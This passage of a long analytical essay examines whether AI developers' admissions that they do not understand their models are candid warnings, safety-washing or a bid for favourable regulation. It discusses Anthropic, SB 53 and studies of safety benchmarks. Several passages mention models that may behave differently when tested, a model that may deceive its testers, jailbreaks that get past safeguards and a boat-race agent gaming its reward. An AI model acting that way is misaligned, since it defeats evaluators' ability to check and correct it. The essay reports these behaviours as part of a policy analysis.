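A developer could do all of this and still have its model cause a harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. *Let Me Take Over* says that existing moral and legal frameworks do not clearly settle who should answer for what an autonomous system does, and calls this an "accountability gap". It responds that the people and organisations that benefit from the system can be made to answer, even though the system cannot. This seems right, provided that answering for a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as an enforceable duty to explain oneself to some forum, take its questions and perhaps suffer sanctions. That duty can fall on someone who did nothing wrong but is best placed to explain or to pay. An airline has to account for a crash even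 if nobody could have predicted the fault. So even if every premise of the four-step argument were true, it would show only that the company was not to blame, and the company could still have to account for the harm.

The argument also conflicts with what developers say when they release their models. In Geneva, Altman defended OpenAI's releases by calling the behaviour of its systems "extremely well characterized." A company that has given this assurance cannot easily argue, after its system causes harm, that nobody could have foreseen it.

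### Governing a system without its mechanism

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that people can always understand a technology at a higher level than its machinery. He opposes the kind of reply in which a developer accepts that it must answer for a model but says it has nothing to tell anyone, because nobody can explain what the model did. Kroll names two ways to understand a system. Investigators can examine its design and goals by asking what the builders wanted, what they assumed and which choices they made. They can also examine its behaviour by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Kroll grants that systems become black boxes, but he attributes this to "traditional power structures" and regards algorithms themselves as "fundamentally understandable."

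An audit of face-analysis software is an example of the second way. Ethan Zuckerman, who advised the researcher Joy Buolamwini at MIT, recalls it in the Reimagining the Internet interview *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that many such systems had trouble identifying the gender of people with darker skin. They could show this without explaining any of the systems' weights, and the companies could not reply that the error was unknowable.

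Kroll assumes that people build or operate software for a specific purpose. That was a fair description of a program that guesses gender from a photograph, but a general chatbot does whatever its users ask, so nobody can list its purposes in advance or test it for all of them. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently when tested. When Kroll calls software "fundamentally understandable", he is therefore too confident about what goes on inside such models, and somewhat too confident about their behaviour.

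His advice still works for the decisions around the model, because people made those decisions and can explain them in ordinary language. Anthropic, for example, chose to release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. Someone judging that decision could ask what Anthropic knew, when it knew it, who objected and what else it considered.

Much of the accountability the public wants is of this kind. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights holds that people should know when a company or agency uses AI in a consequential decision about them, such as one on a mortgage or a job, and should have some recourse if they disagree. Neither demand requires interpretability research. Nelson raised a related concern about government with Justin Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*. She fears that agencies will use AI in ways that make "bigger, denser black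 boxes" of their own procedures, a problem of administration as much as of neural networks.

Sometimes a person is entitled to reasons for a decision. Someone refused a mortgage may want to know why, and a record of the bank's purposes and the model's test scores will not explain the refusal. If nobody understands how the model reached its decision, the bank cannot give her an adequate answer. But the bank could have avoided this by using a simpler method, or a human being, for a decision it would have to explain.

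### Treating AI as an exception

Several critics argue that AI has escaped the questions companies usually have to answer about products such as lifts and pesticides because people think of it as unlike any earlier technology. In the interview with Zuckerman, Nelson disputes the idea that AI forces trade-offs nobody has faced before. She says governments weigh safety against productivity all the time, and sometimes get it wrong and adjust. Zuckerman agrees that "these are not waters we have never sailed in before," nearly the opposite of Altman's 2026 remark about "sailing in unknown waters."

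Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, trace the problem to the term "AI", which covers many different programs, along with the data centres, workers and companies behind them. When people speak of AI as a single autonomous agent, it becomes a scapegoat and draws attention away from the firms that build and deploy these systems. This is the barrier Nissenbaum described, but the scapegoat is now a whole category of technology rather than an individual computer. Luccioni and LaCroix think that protesters strengthen the illusion of a single agent when they direct their anger at "AI", and would prefer that governments use existing regulation.

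*The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, a paper on free will in biological and artificial systems, describes a "Gorgian fallacy", the mistake of crediting a machine with agency because its words are convincing. The name comes from the Greek orator Gorgias, who defended Helen of Troy partly by arguing that persuasive speech had overpowered her. According to the paper, the self-serving form of the fallacy presents a failure of human engineering and oversight as a property of the machine. The paper proposes human failure as the null hypothesis, meaning the explanation to keep until evidence rules it out. It cites a result in which the ordinary safeguards of a real deployment cut a model's harmful behaviour by more than a hundredfold. If safeguards matter that much, any account of what went wrong should include a decision to run a model without them.

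An investigation can sensibly start with what the company neglected, but it should not stop there. An engineer looking into a bridge collapse may find that the owner skipped inspections and also that the steel failed in a way nobody had described before. Builders of other bridges need to know about the second finding too. Some things about AI models are unusual, including how many uses one product has, so lawmakers may have to adapt rules that require a product to be fit for its purpose, but the existing rules can still apply while they do.

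### How far the tobacco comparison holds

The tobacco comparison is the most vivid part of Nelson's case and the easiest to attack, because cigarette companies denied a danger they knew about, whereas AI developers announce one they are unsure of. A cigarette company acting like OpenAI in 1955 would have told smokers that its product was getting stronger every year and that nobody fully understood the consequences. Altman also posts his doubts publicly on X, whereas Brown & Williamson's memo about doubt was internal.

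The comparison also implies that somebody knew more than they admitted, but there is little sign that anyone secretly understands the inner workings of models. University researchers say they do not understand them either, and a company that did would have strong commercial reasons to use that knowledge. The comparison fits much better when a company has test results or records of incidents and lets the public believe that nobody knows.

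Nelson's defenders can answer that the two industries have delay in common. In January 1954 American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and promised money for research. At the time, nobody could say exactly how smoke turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one. The companies were wrong to treat such gaps in knowledge as a reason to wait, because statistics already showed that smokers were dying of lung cancer far more often than other people. An AI company can delay in the same way if it is asked about injuries that anyone could count and replies, truthfully, that the mechanism is unknown. In both industries the companies also pay for much of the research that everyone is supposedly waiting for, and go on selling the product in the meantime.

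Cigarette makers' denials gave governments a reason to delay, but an AI developer's warning gives them a reason to act and puts on record that the company knew of a risk. Admitting ignorance postpones accountability only if people accept that no one can be held responsible until the science is finished. Society + Technology at UW reports that Nelson urged her Seattle audience to reject this idea and to design policies instead of treating the unknown as inevitable. A developer could follow the same advice by saying which uses of its model it will hold back until it understands more.

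## The views that the admissions are safety-washing or a bid for favourable rules

Critics who call admissions of ignorance safety-washing say that a company earns a reputation for responsibility by confessing its doubts, then releases its models as before. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. They think the company frightens lawmakers with a technology nobody understands so that they will pass rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. People often make both charges against the same company, usually Anthropic, although a company seeking capture needs strict rules and one that only wants to look responsible has no use for them.

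### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

The terms "ethics-washing" and "safety-washing" are modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies "ethics-washing" to cases in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". In such cases, a company publishes its values, but its managers still base their decisions on product plans and release dates.

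Some people in AI ethics remember hearing "safety-washing" by 2018, but the term spread among AI safety researchers after a 2022 post on a forum where many of them write. Money and attention were pouring into the field, and the post predicted that people would present other work as safety work to get a share. Its example was a start-up that planned to teach models to operate as much software as it could, and called this the safest route to general intelligence. The post also conceded that greenwashing can do some good, since a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels saves water even if its main aim is a lower water bill.

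Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety.

### Safer, or just more capable?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used data to test part of the accusation by asking whether a model that does better on a safety test is safer or only more capable.

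They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted combination on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other.

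| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round safeguards | −31.4% |
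| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with capability. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. A developer could raise its score on safety tests such as ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, then announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind made this kind of mistake with a bias test whose correlation with capability was 76.8%.

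Even the choice of formula for measuring calibration can mislead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score for a right-or-wrong question is the average of (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, while one that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with Brier scores but only 20.1% with a measure based on the first term alone.

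An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high. If bigger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the improvement would probably have come anyway, so it is a poor reason to credit a developer with safety work. Overall risk may also rise, since the more capable models contained more knowledge about making weapons.

Later studies found a less consistent pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the test results of models from 2024 and 2025 with a knowledge score based on two exams. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlation for blackmail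 and leaks moved to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks to +0.34, so neither looks stable. They also found that on one well-known safety test, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer over many steps, still found that more capable models were generally safer, though capability did not guarantee safety. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared 22 models and concluded that differences in safety did not come solely from computing power or general capability. Readers of a system card therefore cannot tell whether a good score reflects safety work unless the developer reports the benchmark's correlation with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

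Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, while just two tested for behaviour nobody had foreseen. If a developer says that nobody knows what its model might do, good scores on the usual tests should therefore offer little reassurance.

### From test scores to public statements

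Ren and colleagues name public relations as one source of safety-washing, because companies under pressure report flattering scores to look responsible. Other critics say companies use their public statements in the same way. In *Disclosure and Dissolution*, Matthews (2026), an artist and doctoral researcher in London, accuses Anthropic of "managed explainability" in presenting Claude Mythos Preview. Matthews objects that Anthropic described the model as both dangerous and necessary, and says it fitted its disclosures to its competitive position rather than to genuine accountability. In Matthews's view, "we built something and don't fully understand it" will not sell, so companies turn their uncertainty into a boast about capability or a warning about a threat to humanity.

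This is a plausible reading of how Anthropic talks, but Matthews's short essay, written for a workshop on AI and the arts, does not compare what Anthropic disclosed with what it knew. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* makes a narrower complaint, which is easier to check because it only requires comparing Anthropic's safety policy with the dates. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changes the analysis when that model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. The post argues that Anthropic did not do this on time for Mythos, although a late document is a smaller failing than a missing safeguard.

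The cynics' favourite evidence is that Anthropic sold the public a version of Mythos with guardrails, named Fable, two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who regard such warnings as marketing. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, adds that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning, and that the company then "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door." But a careful company would also hold back a dangerous model, build protections and then release it. Whether this was safety-washing depends on how well the guardrails work, which the rise in valuation does not show.

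Researchers have tried to compare companies' words with their conduct more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited Anthropic with reporting safety results and doing safety research, but found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team. Such assessments can only cover what companies make public. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies report AI risks, likewise notes that outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that manages its risks without disclosing it from one that does not manage them. It also finds that companies which disclose risks gain little credit and may attract criticism, so admitting risks is not a reliable way to improve a company's reputation. Anthropic may be an exception, since Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that the company's emphasis on safety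 was helping it win large business customers.

### Clark's creature and Sacks's accusation

The dispute over regulatory capture became a public quarrel in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who turn the light on AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine."

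One of his reasons was that AI systems are more like something grown than something made, and "we do not fully understand" them. Another was that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of being aware of its situation. He also recalled a program that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race. Instead, it kept circling to hit the same target because that scored more points, even as it crashed and caught fire.

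The boat is good evidence that a program can pursue the wrong goal, but odd evidence that AI systems are mysterious creatures, since anyone who watched it could see what had gone wrong. Calling them creatures makes them sound more frightening without adding to the evidence. Clark wrote that his policy ideas did not depend on whether the systems were really self-aware. His request was fairly modest. He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data on employment, mental health and misaligned systems. But he added that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

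David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was such a reader. The next day he wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and compared the rules he favoured to labels on food and medicine. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that after the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks said the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. This was a different accusation, since a company might force its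 politics on people without gaining an advantage over its competitors.

Anthropic replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei (2025) wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us." He said the company wanted a single national standard and had supported a California law only because Congress was too slow. He answered the charge of political bias partly by admitting that models learn from their data "in ways that are not yet well-understood" and that developers never fully control what the models produce. The two outside studies he also cited were a better defence, because the admission, though true, would equally excuse a biased model.

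Some journalists who followed the quarrel thought Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience with corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The headline of Lee's (2025) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, also presented the company's position as a matter of principle.

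These judgements are some evidence against a cynical plot, but they do not settle either charge. A sincere executive can still prefer rules that happen to suit the company. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but still accuses the company of "tractability washing". Shapira means that by building AI while warning about it, Anthropic makes the danger look manageable and makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to carry on.

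### The quarrel with Nvidia

A similar argument had broken out that summer with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. On a podcast, Amodei rejected the idea that he "thinks he's the only one who can build this safely" and so wants to control the industry, calling it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." The wording is his paraphrase of a view that Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, attributes to figures like Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic added that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and had argued for a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too.

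Nvidia responded by accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Amodei had made the accusation easier by calling open source a "red herring", on the grounds that people cannot read a published language model as they can read ordinary code. This comes closer than anything in Clark's essay to using professed ignorance against a rival product, and it is a weak argument. Even if people cannot explain a model they download, they can run it, adapt it, experiment on it and use it instead of paying for Anthropic's models.

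### The test of California's SB 53

If admissions of ignorance are safety-washing, we would expect a company that makes them to resist binding rules, because the rules would force it to do what it would rather only talk about. A company seeking regulatory capture would instead ask for rules that burden its smaller rivals more. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, the law behind much of the October quarrel, allows a partial test of these predictions.

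SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before asking a group of experts for advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. The Decoder reports that no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and that OpenAI said only after it had passed that it could "live with it."

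This is some evidence against the safety-washing charge, since Anthropic asked for rules it could not drop when they became inconvenient. But it isn't strong evidence, because the rules were easy for Anthropic to accept. Senator Scott Wiener's office, which sponsored the bill, says it turns into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law also covers only catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as foreseeable risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A company that cared mainly about its image could support a law like this, so support for compulsory audits would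 have been better evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

SB 53 does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well, at least as Sacks made it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers "frontier developers", who train models with very large amounts of computing power, and puts further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue threshold. By then Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. The law does not cover a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model without training a frontier model itself.

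But Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. For a small firm this mostly means stating a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, at a trivial cost compared with training the model.

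The evidence also does not support Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation, at least in this case. The governor's experts supplied much of the policy, and the state senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic helped shape the text, but the part it says it proposed reduced the law's burden on small companies.

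A better argument for capture would be that the law puts Anthropic's large rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic was already paying to test its models and publish the results, so requiring every big developer to do the same would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had been cutting corners. Wiener's office says the bill is meant to create a "level playing field". But the public may want that too, and a rule is not bad just because one company finds it easier to obey. The suspicion would be more serious if Anthropic used SB 53 as a first step towards rules requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model.

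By August 2026, Sacks had left his White House post and was warning against "a DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, where models would queue for testing and approval. Amodei had already written on X that Anthropic tried to design rules that would slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided mostly with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Queues would matter more in AI than in catering, because a model can fall behind its rivals within months and a small developer has less money to live on while it waits. A licensing system would therefore give Sacks's charge much more force than SB 53 does, unless it exempted small developers or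 tested their models quickly.

### The interests on each side

Anthropic has plenty to gain from being believed. It sells to businesses that want a supplier they can trust, and in August 2026 it was preparing to offer shares to the public. Controls on chip exports to China, which it supports on national security grounds, would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's accusers have as much at stake as it does. Sacks was a venture capitalist while he advised the president on what the rules should be, and venture capitalists profit when start-ups grow quickly with few rules. Nvidia would lose sales under the export controls that Anthropic wants, and benefits when more companies build and run their own models. Elon Musk, who cheered Sacks on, owns a rival developer. 404 Media agreed that Clark's essay was self-serving, but remarked that Sacks and Musk had found "a much better way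 to influence AI regulation" by working for the president. Some investors also had reason to play down developers' ignorance of their models, and told governments that researchers had already solved the black-box problem.

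## The view that the admissions are candid warnings

If investors were telling governments that researchers had solved the black-box problem, a developer that said the opposite was correcting a mistake that could have influenced the law. People who take the admissions as candid warnings want developers to make such corrections. Most customers, voters and ministers assume that a company understands what it sells, and they will keep assuming this about AI companies unless an insider tells them otherwise.

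### What Amodei says nobody understands

Amodei gave the fullest statement of this view from inside the industry in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually does well. Like his co-founder Jack Clark, he compares making a model to growing something. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that represent something a person can recognise) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3% at most.

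Developers can still judge a model by its behaviour, and for most faults this works. A test in French, for example, will show whether a model is bad at French. But a model that tends to deceive people may also deceive its testers, and Amodei compares testing for this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Misuse raises a similar problem, because the only way to learn that a particular jailbreak exists is to find it. So although tests can prove that a model is dangerous in either of these ways, passing them doesn't prove that it is safe.

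Amodei admits that the same opacity makes danger hard to demonstrate. Nobody had yet seen solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in realistic conditions, partly because nobody could look inside a model and catch it planning to do so. He says he can sympathise with people who find the theoretical arguments "laughably unconvincing", and adds in a footnote that he does not think there is truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI.

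Few advertisers would concede so much. But the argument may also sound like a theory that nobody can refute, since it uses opacity to explain why there is so little evidence. Amodei is right that a clean result from a weak test should reassure people very little. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that tests never flag an honest model. If a test catches nine in ten deceptive models and this model passes, the chance falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%. If the test catches only two in ten, the chance falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. But opacity gives nobody a reason to start at 10% instead of 0.1%. That reason has to come from a theory of how training shapes models, or from evidence such as the staged blackmail test that Anthropic published a month later.

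His requests were modest given how worried he was. He asked companies and universities to work harder on interpretability, which he expected to become a reliable way to diagnose faults within five to ten years. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, but not to require interpretability tests, because the field was too young for anyone to say what such a law should contain. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use some of that time to understand their models. He feared that extremely capable systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Researchers have made progress since then, but they still cannot fully explain any leading model.

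### People with no model to sell

Independent scientists say much the same. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, whose research helped to create deep learning, said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that "we still don't know how to make sure powerful AIs will not harm people". He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition, as quoted by Computer Weekly, found that models' new abilities and behaviour are "often difficult to predict, even for developers." He told Transformer in an interview about that edition that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging.

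A sceptic could reply that these experts have absorbed the companies' view. Outside researchers rely on developers for access to the newest models and for much of what they know about them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* before publication, and its informal reviewers included James Manyika, the Google executive who made the claim about "all of Bengali".

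But the writers had full discretion over the text, and none of them is listed as working for a large AI developer. Their senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, who accuses companies of passing off strategic opacity as inevitable. She may not agree with every sentence, but a company choosing a friendly panel would be unlikely to have picked her. Bengio had read the arguments about AI safety for years without taking them seriously. He says he changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that progress was faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and he began to think about his grandchild's future. University researchers can also check the narrower claim about how models work inside, by downloading an open model and finding that they cannot explain it.

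Bengio has an interest of his own, since someone offering a safer design has a reason to stress that the present ones are unsafe. He founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls "Scientist AI", and told Fortune (2026) that he was now very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. Fortune also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. Experts agree much more about how little anyone understands these models than about how dangerous that is, so their agreement on the lack of understanding should not count as evidence of danger.

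### What candour costs

Supporters also argue that a company would not invent admissions that give customers a reason to leave. Amodei writes in his essay that opacity keeps AI out of financial and safety-critical work where a few mistakes could do great harm, and legally prevents lenders from using some models to assess mortgages. In early 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

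His interviewer there said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". Amodei answered that the company had paid for years of interpretability research with no commercial value and published it for rivals to use. He added that it had delayed its first model by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or market position. One was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release from February until June, which he said had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

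Amodei has also called for stricter regulation. In 2025 he compared slowing the industry to stopping a freight train with your toe, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he asks for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the use of AI to build more capable AI.

These sacrifices may be smaller than they look. In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" in such a close race. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market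 opened. The article also mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so it is unclear what investors were responding to. But they plainly did not regard the delay as a disaster. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

Outsiders cannot check most of his figures either, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned by acting differently. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who worries about AI, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes does good things "at substantial cost". But a company that invites regulation may still want to choose which regulation it gets. Mowshowitz says a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

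A television interview suggests that some warnings can hurt a developer's business. In September 2026 Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res, the pen name of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, accuses him of playing the danger down, the opposite of the charge of hype. If frightening people were good for business, a chief executive preparing to sell shares should have been glad of the question. But the episode also suggests that Amodei is less candid when a frank answer would hurt his business.

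### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 an admission of ignorance changed how Anthropic released a model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. The policy's AI Safety Levels are modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for germs. Amodei said at the CFR event that the third level, ASL-3, was for models that could let an unskilled person do work on weapons that would now take something like a doctorate in virology.

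When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached the relevant capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was far enough below it. Under this rule, not knowing how dangerous a model is increases a company's obligations instead of excusing it from them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Separate programs checked what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked a narrow range of material about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security measures protected the weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which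 makes files as large as the weights slow to steal. At a megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte.

Other companies did the same. The *International AI Safety Report* says that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

These safeguards are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because they use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But they were not a great sacrifice, since Anthropic expected the extra computing to be "moderate" and Amodei had already said that the company could block such tasks and keep its models commercially viable.

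### What became of the promises

Anthropic can change the safety rules it writes for itself, and it did so shortly before it released Opus 4. According to its history of the policy, on 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had also dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that changes needed the board's approval. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up copy of the policy that few people would read.

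A bigger change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor reports that the new version dropped this pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company's new safety roadmap sets public goals instead of hard commitments, and Anthropic grades itself on them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first.

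Anthropic (2026) gave its own ignorance as one of its reasons for weakening its promises that year. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish there are more powerful models to worry about. Uncertainty about the risk had led Anthropic to strengthen its own safeguards in 2025, but it was not enough to persuade other companies or governments to act, a difficulty that Amodei's essay had predicted.

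Its other reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards without government help. These are real problems, but the company gave up its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it, as critics of voluntary rules had predicted.

The safeguards have remained in place. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that between April and September 2026 the company was still offering rewards to people who could get past its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic has also continued to act before it is certain. That November, it told prospective investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Three weeks later, it delayed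 its next model.

Anthropic's conduct since 2025 suggests that it is sincere in its warnings about the risks, but gives outsiders little reason to rely on what it says it will do. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

### Whether "no idea" is an exaggeration

People who worry about AI also disagree about how to describe developers' ignorance of their models to the public. Some object that the popular summary, "we have no idea how it works," is false. They concede that nobody can follow every step by which a model turns a prompt into an answer, but argue that people are comfortable with many things they do not understand in that much detail. They also accept that AI may be about as unpredictable as the weather, but nobody would say that meteorologists have no idea how weather works.

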